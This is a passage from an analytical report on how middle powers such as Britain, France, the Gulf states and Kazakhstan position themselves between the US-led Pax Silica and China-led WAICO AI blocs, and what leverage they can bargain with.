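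In a military race, Britain would be more important. It has about 225 nuclear warheads, and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, has shared intercepts with its American counterpart since the 1940s. Britain and the United States also belong to the Five Eyes intelligence group with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If the United States shares its best AI systems with only a few allies, Britain will almost certainly be among them.

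These ties are also the best argument for leaving Britain out. It carries its nuclear warheads on American-made Trident missiles drawn from a shared stock in Georgia, and it relies on American intelligence as much as on its own. Britain could add to American strength, but it probably wouldn't make any decision about the AI race that Washington firmly opposed.

### France and the European Union

France is more independent. It has about 290 nuclear warheads and builds its own missiles to carry them. It gets around two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, which leaves it with a surplus that data centres could use. It also has Mistral, the closest thing to a frontier lab outside American or Chinese control. Mistral's largest shareholder is ASML, which invested €1.3 billion in 2025.

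Mistral's independence has limits, though. It trains on Nvidia processors, and Brookings finds that it relies increasingly on Microsoft for financing and customers. It has also started hosting other companies' models and selling computing capacity in Europe, which suggests that making models isn't enough to support a company of its size.

France's claim is much stronger if it can speak for the European Union. The EU has about 450 million mostly wealthy consumers, so in a commercial race both leaders would want its business more than India's. In *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI*, Wang (2026) reports that a Chinese academic advised Beijing to use Trump's presidency to make Chinese products "indispensable" to middle powers. Regulation also gives the EU some influence, but developers can delay a product or leave out a feature in Europe without changing what they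 build for everyone else.

The EU's spending on its own compute falls far short of its ambitions. In February 2025 it said it would mobilise €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. The European Commission did not open a tender for them until 30 July 2026. The tender covers up to seven sites, with at most €10 billion of public funding, about half of it from the EU, and at least €20 billion from private investors. The whole programme would cost about $35 billion, less than OpenAI alone expected to spend on compute this year. If all seven sites go ahead, each would cost roughly $5 billion, somewhat less than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's single site at Horinger.

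Member states also compete over where the data centres will go, whose company will lead and who will pay. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica. More importantly, national governments issue export licences, so the EU can't decide what ASML sells. If the EU acted as one country, it would have one of the best claims of all, because it would combine ASML, Zeiss, Mistral, a huge market and French nuclear weapons. France has a weaker claim by itself, because neither the United States nor China needs Mistral's model or the French market.

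### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states have money, energy and governments that can approve a data centre quickly. Abu Dhabi's state funds manage well over $1 trillion, and one of them, MGX, has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Saudi Arabia's main state fund manages more than $900 billion. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia both have plenty of gas and some of the world's cheapest solar power.

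The UAE and Saudi Arabia plan to build very large data centres. The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would use about as much electricity as the UAE's four nuclear reactors produce. It could hold more than 2 million Blackwell-class processors, going by the power needs in Leicht's budget. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, wants nearly 2 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and about 6 by 2034, and has agreed to build 500 megawatts with xAI. Chip supplies have been much smaller than these plans would need. In November 2025 the United States allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors each.

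Chatham House uses the UAE as its example of a country that sided with the United States from a strong position. The UAE gave up the aim of full technological independence in return for American data centres and access to advanced models. The risk is that it now relies on one country staying willing and able to supply it. The UAE started earlier than Saudi Arabia and has more experience with AI, but Saudi Arabia has more land and a much larger home market.

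The Gulf states would supply compute and capital, and might tip the balance if China had chips to offer them. But the United States controls the processors, and Gulf money is replaceable as long as five American companies can spend more than $700 billion in a year. Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites have also made the Gulf a less attractive location. The Gulf states would become much more important if investors lost confidence in AI or American communities refused more data centres.

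### Israel, Singapore and Canada

Israel would count partly as a supplier. In 2020 Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli company, for about $7 billion, and Israeli engineers still design much of the equipment that connects thousands of processors to train one model. Israel also has an undeclared nuclear arsenal and some of the world's best hackers. Israel and the United States are widely believed to have created Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges. It is the best-known case of one state sabotaging another's strategic technology programme. But Nvidia owns the networking business, and Israel uses its military and cyber forces mostly against enemies in its own region. It has no obvious reason to attack an AI project in either the United States or China.

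Singapore is a trading hub for AI chips. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers there but shipped less than 2% of its products to the country. Most of that trade is legal, but in 2025 Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, so stricter checks in Singapore could have some effect on the race, though smugglers would probably move to Malaysia or elsewhere. Singapore also has little land or power for data centres. Chatham House considers it well suited to hedging because it has the expertise to combine systems from several countries and faces no immediate threat to its survival.

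Canada helped to invent modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton did much of their most influential work there, and the country still has the AI company Cohere, hydroelectric power and uranium. In June 2026 the government announced an AI strategy worth C$2.3 billion ($1.6 billion), with a "sovereign AI foundation" as one of its pillars. But American companies can already get most of what Canada offers by hiring its researchers and buying its electricity. Ilya Sutskever, for example, was one of Hinton's students and co-founded OpenAI.

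### North Korea and Pakistan

North Korea has around 50 nuclear warheads and no notable AI industry, but it is very good at theft. The FBI blames it for stealing $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. North Korea also places workers in remote jobs at American companies under false identities, and one American woman helped them defraud more than 300 companies. A worker like that inside an AI lab could be more useful to North Korea than any hacker outside it. North Korea would count as a disrupter, especially because it could attack South Korea's memory-chip factories. However, its hackers mostly want money, and a war in Korea would probably start for reasons unrelated to AI.

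Pakistan is harder to justify including. It has about 170 nuclear warheads, but it built them to deter India. In 2025 it set aside 2,000 megawatts of electricity for cryptocurrency mining and AI data centres, although it has few advanced processors to run. A war between Pakistan and India could close the Indian offices that help to design American chips. That risk is a reason to worry about South Asia, but Pakistan has no policy towards the AI race that either leader would much want to change.

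### Who would replace Australia or Iran?

If there were only seven places, Australia and Iran would be the most likely to lose theirs, but not on every criterion.

| Criterion | Does Australia stay? | Does Iran stay? | Best replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies something that is very hard to replace | No | No | The Netherlands, Germany |
| Could come closest to building frontier AI | No | No | Britain, France |
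| Has a market or capital that both leaders want | No | No | France (for the EU), the UAE |
| Could affect a war over Taiwan | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| Could damage or steal AI infrastructure, and might want to | No | Yes | North Korea |
| Has nuclear weapons that could stop a decisive strategic advantage | No | No | Britain, France |

Australia does best if the criterion is importance in a war over Taiwan, because the United States would want its bases and the intelligence station at Pine Gap. Iran stays on the list by that criterion because it could close the Strait of Hormuz again. Nuclear weapons, the last criterion, matter only in a race to superintelligence. A leader that had neutralised Chinese and Russian nuclear weapons would still have to worry about French ones if France opposed it, and British ones in the less likely case that Britain did.

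The Netherlands should replace Australia under the broader test of what would change for the United States and China if a country acted differently. Australian refineries could one day protect the United States from a Chinese ban on gallium or rare earth exports, but Dutch machines and maintenance already affect how many chips China can make. Australia would also side with the United States under almost any government, so its choice is easier to predict than the Dutch one.

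Iran should probably keep its place, though the UAE, the best alternative, comes close and would be the better choice in a purely commercial race. Most of the UAE's planned compute doesn't exist yet, while Iran has already put American data centres out of action and disrupted the world's helium supply. If the Abu Dhabi campus were running at full size and training frontier models, the UAE would have the better claim, and Iran would have a much more valuable target within range.

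## How do Washington and Beijing draw other countries into their AI blocs?

Washington attracts partners by offering the best chips and models, and it can refuse both to countries it doesn't trust. Beijing offers cheap technology, training and a say in international rules, and so far asks for little in return. Both blocs grew quickly in 2026, but joining either has committed governments to very little. American decisions about particular exports have affected them much more.

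### What Pax Silica's members promise

The Pax Silica Declaration takes up about a page, and none of it is legally binding. In the text that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published, signatories mostly promise to "encourage", "seek" and "endeavor". They say they want to:

- rely less on risky suppliers and more on partners they trust
- work together on every layer of the AI stack, from refining minerals to building frontier models
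- respond to overproduction and to dumping, which means selling abroad at unfairly low prices
- help one another keep outsiders from gaining control of sensitive technology and infrastructure
- give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology

The declaration doesn't mention China, but Western governments usually direct the complaints about overproduction and dumping at Chinese industry. The promise of access probably matters most to countries without a chip industry. The promise has no deadline and doesn't define a trusted partner, so in practice the United States decides who qualifies, because it licenses exports of the best chips.

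Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, has since added practical benefits for members. Those that ship AI hardware through Panama are to get faster processing under a scheme called Pax Pass, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Members will also get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. But they appear to get less help with selling their own AI, because foreign companies seem to be ineligible for the related American AI Export Program, in which groups of companies sell complete packages of chips, models and applications abroad.

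In November, ten members of Pax Silica went further and agreed in the San Francisco Declaration to treat the protection of AI supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes, yet fewer than half of Pax Silica's members support it.

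In the Philippines, membership has caused a row over sovereignty. The country plans a 4,000-acre industrial zone for chips and AI hardware north of Manila. In May, Joshua Bingcang, who heads the agency developing the site, said Washington had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for American staff to have diplomatic immunity. He said Manila had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors.

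### How many countries have signed?

The declaration had 25 signatories in August 2026, 24 countries and the European Union, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF.

| Period | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January–February 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates, India | 10 |
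| March–May 2026 | Sweden, Finland, Philippines, Norway | 14 |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 24 |
| July 2026 | Italy | 25 |

The Dutch signature is the least certain. The Netherlands had taken part since December without signing, and it appears to have signed with the June group. That would fit the ten new signatories reported that week in *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (MLex, 2026) and the July list of 24 Pax Silica members in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026).

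The higher figure of 35 refers to a different document, the AI Opportunity Statement, which governments signed in Washington on 25 June. Its signatories favour pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. Some lists of Pax Silica members also include Paraguay and Portugal, probably because their compilers confused the two documents.

The EU's accession to Pax Silica has the most economic weight. The European Commission said the EU joined to strengthen supply chains, coordinate better with trusted partners and create new opportunities for European business (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

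### WAICO and its members

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025. China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The agreement creates an independent international organisation to promote cooperation on AI and its governance.

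WAICO will have a council that takes decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai that carries them out. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists three priorities for it in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026): building AI skills in developing countries, matching suppliers with customers, and supporting the United Nations' work on AI. In August the organisation was still settling its leadership. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, according to a foreign ministry briefing reported in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026). So WAICO has a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica, but it has barely started work.

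The number of founders rose after the ceremony because the agreement stayed open for signature until 31 July, according to *Georgian Ambassador Signs Agreement* from Georgia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries signed in the last two days, bringing the total to 37. The Chinese foreign ministry now counts 38, but SESEC's list, compiled from Chinese sources, has only 37.

Official records settle two of the three doubtful cases:

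- Iran is a member but not one of the original 29. Its ambassador signed on 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Iran Joins the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* confirms it.
- Singapore is not a member, although some lists include it. Its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament on 9 September that Singapore had received an invitation and would consider it.
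- India declined to join, and it is not on SESEC's list.

WAICO's members have a much larger share of the world's people than of its computing power. The 37 countries on SESEC's list contain about 40% of the world's population, but apart from China, only Russia, Brazil and Malaysia appear in the top 30 of a global AI index that Starr cites, and none of the three ranks above 24th. Pax Silica, by contrast, includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and most of the other countries that supply parts of the AI stack.

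### What each side offers and threatens

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main attraction | The most advanced chips and models, and American investment | Cheap open-weight models, training and a voice in AI rules |
| What it asks for | Distance from Chinese technology, and protection for American technology | Little so far, beyond political support |
| What it can threaten | To refuse chip licences or cut off models | To restrict minerals or access to its market |

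Most of these benefits don't depend on joining a bloc. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, including companies in countries outside WAICO, and Beijing can't take the copy back. Pax Silica members still need an American licence for the best chips. Joining either group is mostly a sign of goodwill, which may help a country negotiate for these benefits.

China's extra benefits for developing countries are modest. Starr reports that China plans 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres for AI applications and wider access to its early-warning weather system. If China divided the places evenly among WAICO's other members alone, each country would get about 27 a year. That could help a small ministry in Lesotho, but it would train few engineers for a country as large as Indonesia.

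A say in the rules may matter more, because many developing countries had little part in writing the existing AI principles and WAICO promises them a place in an organisation from the start. Members also have their own plans for it. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, wants to use it to promote Russian models abroad. SESEC asks whether WAICO will allow real debate or just spread Chinese standards. A country that builds its systems to Chinese standards may later find it expensive to switch, even if WAICO never orders it to do anything.

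The appeal of the American offer depends on the gap between the best AI systems and cheap alternatives, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the frontier premium. If the gap is small, a ministry can use a free Chinese model and lose little, but if it is large, a government without access to American models might be unable to defend its networks against attackers who have them. A large gap makes good relations with the United States more valuable, but it also gives Washington more reason not to share its best systems.

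### The June 2026 cut-off

In early June, Anthropic announced that it was extending access to its strongest model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to disable access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the more limited public version, for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside".

Everyone, including Americans, lost access to the models because the order applied by nationality and Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users it covered. A company can block most users in other countries by their internet addresses, but this order covered a French engineer in San Francisco and not an American in Paris. American export law has long worked this way, treating the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

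According to The National, Anthropic said the department feared that outsiders could tamper with the models or obtain them. There was some reason to suspect a political motive, since the company had refused to remove safeguards from its technology, and Trump had called it "radical left" and ordered federal agencies to stop using it. But the administration also appears to have pressed OpenAI, which had no such feud with the White House, into limiting access to its newest model, GPT-5.6. That suggests the security worry was at least partly real.

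The government later lifted the restrictions on both companies. The State Department was still defending the Anthropic order on 25 June, so the interruption probably lasted weeks.

A hospital in Munich that relied on Fable would have lost access whether Washington was worried about hackers or angry with Anthropic. Winter-Levy expects such restrictions to become more aggressive if AI progress speeds up, because national security agencies will want to limit who can use models with stronger cyber and military abilities. Allied governments might then get special access while their companies and citizens do not.

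Allies reacted surprisingly mildly when their citizens lost access to two American models. India settled for an American promise not to cut off access so abruptly again. None of the 14 earlier signatories left Pax Silica, and ten more joined in the last week of June. Less than two weeks after the cutoff, Helberg told the governments gathered in Washington that they should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

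This doesn't show that the governments were unconcerned. They had probably agreed to sign before 12 June, and pulling out would not have restored anyone's access. Some may have concluded that they would be safer inside the group, where they could at least complain to the people in charge. But being among America's closest technology partners had not protected the 15 countries whose institutions had just gained access to Mythos.

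### Does Washington make countries choose?

The State Department reportedly drafted a letter that would bar members of Pax Silica from also belonging to WAICO. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter or adopted its terms.

The department's public position is better evidence. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) reports that in October the department said countries can't be trusted partners while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence" (meaning AI). The word "substantively" leaves room for exceptions. A country might be able to sign the WAICO agreement and attend its meetings but not, say, adopt its technical standards or host Chinese data centres.

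The Pax Silica Declaration has no procedure for expelling members. Washington could enforce exclusivity more simply by delaying a country's chip licences without announcing a policy. That gives officials a reason to keep the rule vague, because a vague rule still makes undecided countries cautious and is less likely than a strict one to push them towards China.

Beijing says any country may join WAICO. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told ABC News that China has to court other countries because it is trying to build a coalition, whereas the United States already has a network of allies. China's openness therefore partly reflects weakness. Beijing loses nothing by letting a member join both groups, and each country that does so makes an American demand for loyalty harder to enforce.

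South-East Asia would be the hardest place to make countries choose a side. Seven of the 11 members of ASEAN, the regional association, have joined the Chinese-led WAICO, while the Philippines and Singapore have joined the American-led Pax Silica. Thailand and Timor-Leste are in neither. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, says the two groups are "not necessarily at odds". Singapore's government takes a similar view and told parliament that comparing initiatives one by one was not very meaningful. If Singapore accepted China's invitation to join WAICO, Washington would have to decide whether to punish a founding member of its own group.

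### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan is the only country on the published member lists of both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement.

The country can offer both Washington and Beijing minerals for AI hardware and cheap electricity for data centres. Because it lies between Russia and China, it has to stay on good terms with both, and American investment helps it avoid depending on them completely.

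Kazakhstan looks to the United States for technology partnerships, manufacturing jobs and a place in AI supply chains. It has signed an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build what it calls a "data center valley". It looks to China for investment and a say in regional and global AI standards. Kazakh officials put Chinese direct investment at a record $2.8 billion in 2025, and Xi Jinping met President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in July 2026 to expand cooperation on infrastructure.

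Kazakhstan has given up almost nothing by hedging so far, because neither group has required it to do anything difficult. That could change when it needs the chips. At the prices in Leicht's budget for an allied frontier project, $10 billion would buy roughly 100,000 Blackwell-class processors and the data centres to hold them. Washington allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy about a third as many processors in November 2025, and only after G42 had dropped Huawei equipment.

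American officials would have reason to ask at least as much of Kazakhstan. Its border with Russia is more than 7,000 kilometres long, and Western governments have worried since 2022 about sanctioned goods crossing it. Washington might demand inspections, limits on who can rent the processors, or a ban on Chinese equipment in the data centres. Kazakhstan could probably accept the first two and stay in WAICO. A ban would be much harder, because Chinese companies would lose business and Beijing could respond by slowing trade or investment.

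Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard, told ABC News that Kazakhstan is in a "very precarious spot", although "everyone is hedging". Larger or more closely allied countries would find it difficult to copy Kazakhstan's approach. Washington can tolerate Kazakh membership of WAICO because Kazakhstan makes none of the advanced chips or machines that China wants, but it would react very differently if South Korea joined.

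### Abandonment and entrapment

Japan, South Korea and Australia, unlike Kazakhstan, have alliances with the United States that they could lose. This gives them a problem that the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1984. An ally fears both abandonment, meaning that its patron won't help when the ally needs it, and entrapment, meaning that the patron will drag it into a conflict over interests it doesn't share.

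Reducing one of these risks tends to increase the other. An ally that doubts its patron will defend it can prove its loyalty by hosting bases, joining sanctions and supporting the patron in disputes. This gives the patron more reason to stand by the ally, but it also makes it harder for the ally to stay out of the patron's next war and gives the patron's enemy more reason to attack the ally. If the ally keeps its distance, it is less likely to end up in that war but more likely to face its own enemies alone. In Snyder's account, the ally that depends more on the alliance usually worries more about abandonment, so it gives way more often.

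In AI, abandonment and entrapment can both happen without a war. A government could lose access to a model it relies on, or wait months for a chip licence, without any change in American troop deployments. The defence treaties cover armed attack and don't oblige Washington to share AI. Entrapment can be economic, as when an ally adopts American export controls and China retaliates against it. If the race is to superintelligence, a patron might even abandon its allies after winning, because it would no longer need them once it had a decisive strategic advantage.

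Tokyo has the most to fear from abandonment. It has three nuclear-armed neighbours, China, North Korea and Russia, and it still needs American chips for its planned AI cluster. It has mostly responded by moving closer to Washington. This adds less risk of entrapment than it would for other countries, because Japan's location already exposes it to a war over Taiwan. Its westernmost island is only about 110 kilometres from Taiwan, and American aircraft would probably fly from bases in Okinawa. China would have a strong reason to strike those bases early, whatever Tokyo wanted. Japan has more control over the economic danger, and its reluctance to tighten restrictions on servicing chipmaking machines is an attempt to limit it.

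South Korea wants the United States to stay and deter North Korea, but it fears having to fight China over Taiwan. In a 2006 statement, Seoul accepted that American forces in South Korea might be needed elsewhere, and Washington accepted that South Korea would not be drawn into a regional conflict against its people's will. The allies have no such understanding about memory chips, as the American ban on selling high-bandwidth memory to China showed. Resisting such rules would protect Korean factories in China, but it could annoy an administration whose help Seoul needs on much more than AI.

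Australia is in a different position because it is far from any hostile country. It has little reason to fear that the United States will soon abandon it to an invasion, so it can worry more about being drawn into a war over Taiwan. That helps explain why it refused in 2025 to say in advance what it would do in such a war. But AUKUS makes Australia more dependent on American decisions over several decades. The United States plans to sell it nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s, and under American law the president must first certify that the sale won't weaken the US Navy's own undersea forces. An Australian government that wanted those submarines, and early access to the best military AI, would find it harder to stay out of a war if Washington asked for help.

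## What can third countries bargain for, and when does their leverage work?

Third countries mostly want access to the best AI models without the risk that someone suddenly cuts it off. A few can bargain for it, because the United States would need years to replace the chips, memory or machines they sell. Their leverage works best on things Washington can hand over now, such as processors, and worst on promises about how a superintelligent power would behave later.

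### What do they want?

Allies learned from the June 2026 cut-off that they could lose access to a model overnight, but getting access late is also a disadvantage. According to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, in late May a few American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. An executive order then gave the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release.

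A delay of a few months may do little harm for now. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (Reed, 2026), Leicht points out that if a new product takes two years to produce anyway, it hardly matters that a competitor discovered the right material slightly earlier. The delay would matter more if AI also sped up testing and manufacturing. A country that stayed a few months ahead would then always have the better product and could use what it learned from each version to improve the next.

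Governments also want a share of the gains from AI. Forethought, a research group in Oxford that studies the transition to advanced AI, hopes that access to AI alone might give them one. AI needs factories, expert knowledge and trusted brands to create value, and most of these are outside the United States. If rival labs also undercut one another on price, much of the profit will go to the companies that use AI. But this assumes that AI won't replace the factories and experts. Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* gives the example of weavers, who briefly did well from cheap machine-made yarn before power looms arrived.

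Protection now includes defence against AI. A government whose enemies' hackers use AI will need AI of similar quality to find its own weaknesses before they do. For this reason, Forethought wants allied armed forces to get access to AI comparable to that of American companies and forces.

The most ambitious demand is a say in how superintelligence is used. Forethought suggests starting with requests that Washington could meet today, such as publishing the rules that powerful AI systems in the US government follow and designing military AI to obey international law. Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered another government anything like a veto.

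### Weaponised interdependence

Two countries that trade a lot have reason to stay on good terms, because both would lose from a break. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that trade also gives some governments a means of coercion. Economic networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because a newcomer gains most by connecting to the hubs that others already use. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

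Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging network that banks use for international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

Both effects exist in AI. Google could report on how Iranian hackers used Gemini because the model runs on Google's own computers, and the June order showed how fast Washington can shut foreigners out.

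A country doesn't necessarily control a hub on its territory, as the Netherlands has found with ASML. Coercion also encourages the victim to look for another supplier, as South Korea did when Japan restricted hydrogen fluoride exports in 2019. Governments therefore have reason to save a chokepoint for something important.

### How much can a supplier demand?

Economists often start from a model that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Each side has an outside option, which is what it would get without a deal. The surplus is whatever a deal adds to the two outside options combined. If both sides bargain equally well, each gets its outside option plus half the surplus:

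*supplier's payoff = supplier's outside option + ½ × (value of the deal − both outside options)*

Suppose a chip supplier and the United States can together earn $100 billion a year from AI. (All numbers here are invented.) Without a deal, the United States would earn $20 billion with the chips it already has, and the supplier would earn $10 billion from other customers. The surplus from a deal is therefore $70 billion. Splitting it equally adds $35 billion to each side, so the supplier gets $45 billion and the United States gets $55 billion.

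If the United States then starts building its own factories, a breakdown in the talks would hurt it less.

| Replacement for the supplier | US outside option | Surplus | US payoff | Supplier's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20bn | $70bn | $55bn | $45bn |
| Partly ready | $50bn | $40bn | $70bn | $30bn |
| Nearly complete | $80bn | $10bn | $85bn | $15bn |
| Complete | $90bn | $0 | $90bn | $10bn |

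Each $10 billion added to the American outside option costs the supplier $5 billion, so the supplier loses bargaining power well before the new factories can fully replace it.

Another customer would improve the supplier's terms. If China offered enough to raise the supplier's outside option from $10 billion to $30 billion, the supplier's payoff with no American replacement would rise from $45 billion to $55 billion. The supplier would not have to sell China any chips to get this increase, as long as Washington believed that it would sell them.

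Threats of retaliation have the opposite effect. Suppose Washington would respond to a breakdown in talks with tariffs that cost the supplier $40 billion and the United States $10 billion. The supplier's outside option falls to minus $30 billion and the American one to $10 billion. The supplier then settles for $30 billion, the same amount it would get if a replacement were partly ready, without Washington having to impose the tariffs.

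A supplier can also get a smaller share of a larger sum. If advances in AI made a deal worth $300 billion, but the United States could earn $200 billion without the supplier, the supplier would get $55 billion. That is more money than before but only 18% of the total, down from 45%. This helps explain how Leicht can expect both that chokepoints will become more valuable as AI improves and that the terms for middle powers will get worse.

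The equal split is only a starting assumption. In economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, the side that loses less by waiting gets the larger share. This is a problem for most chip suppliers. If South Korea stopped selling memory, it would lose export income immediately, while American labs could keep using the processors they already had. A Dutch embargo on new chipmaking machines would take even longer to affect the labs.

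Russia and Iran have little to sell, so they have to bargain by threatening damage, which lowers what the other side would get without a deal. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz probably helped it win the June 2026 agreement with Trump, but the agreement soon collapsed, so this kind of leverage may not bring lasting gains.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much a country can demand will also depend on how AI develops. Winter-Levy describes four possible futures, based on how fast AI progresses and how far the best systems stay ahead of cheap ones.

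Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. One company or a small group builds systems that nobody else can easily copy, because they need enormous amounts of compute and the labs have learned to prevent distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips and restricts its best models, which divides the world into AI haves and have-nots.

The other scenarios seem, from their names, to be slow progress with a large gap (Tiered Access), fast progress with a small gap (Transform or Die), and slow progress with a small gap (Adopt for Advantage). The verdicts below are inferred from what each country has to offer and are not Carnegie's findings.

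| Country | Chokepoint World | Tiered Access | Transform or Die | Adopt for Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Gains leverage but is in more danger | Gains, then loses as the US builds factories | Gains from chip sales | Loses some leverage |
| South Korea | Gains | Gains, then loses as rivals catch up | Gains | Little change |
| Japan | Gains | Gains | Gains if its factories adapt | Gains |
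| Australia | Gets access but has little say | Gains as a trusted ally | Little change | Gains slightly |
| India | Loses | Loses | Loses | Gains |
| Russia | Loses, and may fear for its nuclear deterrent | Loses | Gains weapons but not much else | Gains slightly |
| Iran | Loses | Loses | Gains weapons but not much else | Gains slightly |

Taiwan and South Korea have the most leverage in Chokepoint World because the United States needs their chips urgently and has no time to replace them. Tiered Access could be worse for them in the long run. Slow progress would give the United States years to finish its own chip factories, while the large gap would keep its allies dependent on American models.

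India's results vary the most. In Transform or Die, nearly everyone can get a good model, so the advantage goes to economies that reorganise quickly. India employs millions of people in software and business services, and cheap AI could take over much of that work before those people found other jobs. In Adopt for Advantage, India would have more time and could choose between American models and free Chinese ones. Leicht and Ball's advice to compete at using AI rather than building it also has the best chance of working in that world.

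Small gaps help Russia and Iran because sanctions can't stop them from downloading an open-weight model. Cheap models would improve their drones and hacking, but neither country has the investment or the open economy to benefit much in other ways.

There is evidence for both a large gap and a small one. Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper open models. Leicht expects the followers' lag, now about four months, to grow. Winter-Levy notes that fast progress and a large gap may also occur together, if the fastest progress comes from huge amounts of compute that only one country has. This would make Chokepoint World more likely than a simple grid suggests.

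Winter-Levy recommends looking for chokepoints because they help in almost every future, and most in the dangerous ones. But they take a long time to create. Taiwan started investing in semiconductors by the early 1980s and took decades to become indispensable. A government that starts today might not finish before the most important decisions about AI are made, so the advice is most useful to countries that already have a chokepoint to protect.

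### Four strategies

**Allies could trade their help for a guarantee.** Forethought argues that the United States needs its allies to beat China, and that these allies, mainly Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, should demand something in return for their help. They would supply chips, host data centres and support American foreign policy, and their companies would get frontier AI on the same terms as American companies. If the United States refused, Forethought says, the allies should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Eventually they would also demand that any superintelligence refuse to help the United States or China crush them.

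In Leicht's roadmap, a country could gain leverage by owning a bottleneck, something that will remain scarce when intelligence is cheap. It could control part of the chip supply chain, or be very good at something AI can't do alone, such as running factories. If AI mainly multiplies what an economy can already produce, an ally with strong industry adds capacity for the United States to multiply. Germany or Japan could then trade its industrial capacity for model access and military protection.

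Leicht's roadmap advised countries to get just enough compute for their most important domestic uses, but he has since become keener on data centres. By June 2026 he was advising countries to build them quickly and rent the capacity to American labs, on condition that the countries could buy any model on sale in the United States. Leicht has also looked at the trade from Washington's side. *Import Imperatives* advises American allies on how to approach AI exports from the United States, following up a report on how the United States could promote those exports.

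Under a Brookings proposal called "modular sovereignty", countries would pool the most expensive things, such as large training runs and computing centres, but keep national control over how they use the results. Members would get access in proportion to what they contributed. The aim is to have enough alternatives that no single supplier can dictate terms.

**Broker between the rivals.** Tran argues that the secrecy and complexity of AI models give middle powers an opening. The United States and China can't easily check each other's claims about their systems, so they may need certificates, audits and rules from countries that both can deal with. Tran describes three ways to do this:

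- South Korea delays commitments. It won temporary American permission to keep supplying its chip factories in China, which gave its companies time to plan.
- Singapore cooperates with different partners on different subjects. It published a framework for governing AI in 2019, and other countries and companies can use it alongside their own rules.
- India tries to change what the rules are for. As host of the G20 in 2023, it shifted the discussion of AI towards economic development.

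Tran doesn't claim that these policies were deliberate strategies or that they caused the results, so the cases are better evidence of how a broker might gain influence than of how much it can gain.

### Would Washington retaliate?

The United States could retaliate against a country that uses its leverage, and could do so outside AI as well. In Reed's interview, Leicht mentions tariffs, an end to intelligence sharing and reduced support over Ukraine, and says that no clever AI policy can deal with threats like these, so a country needs more power in general.

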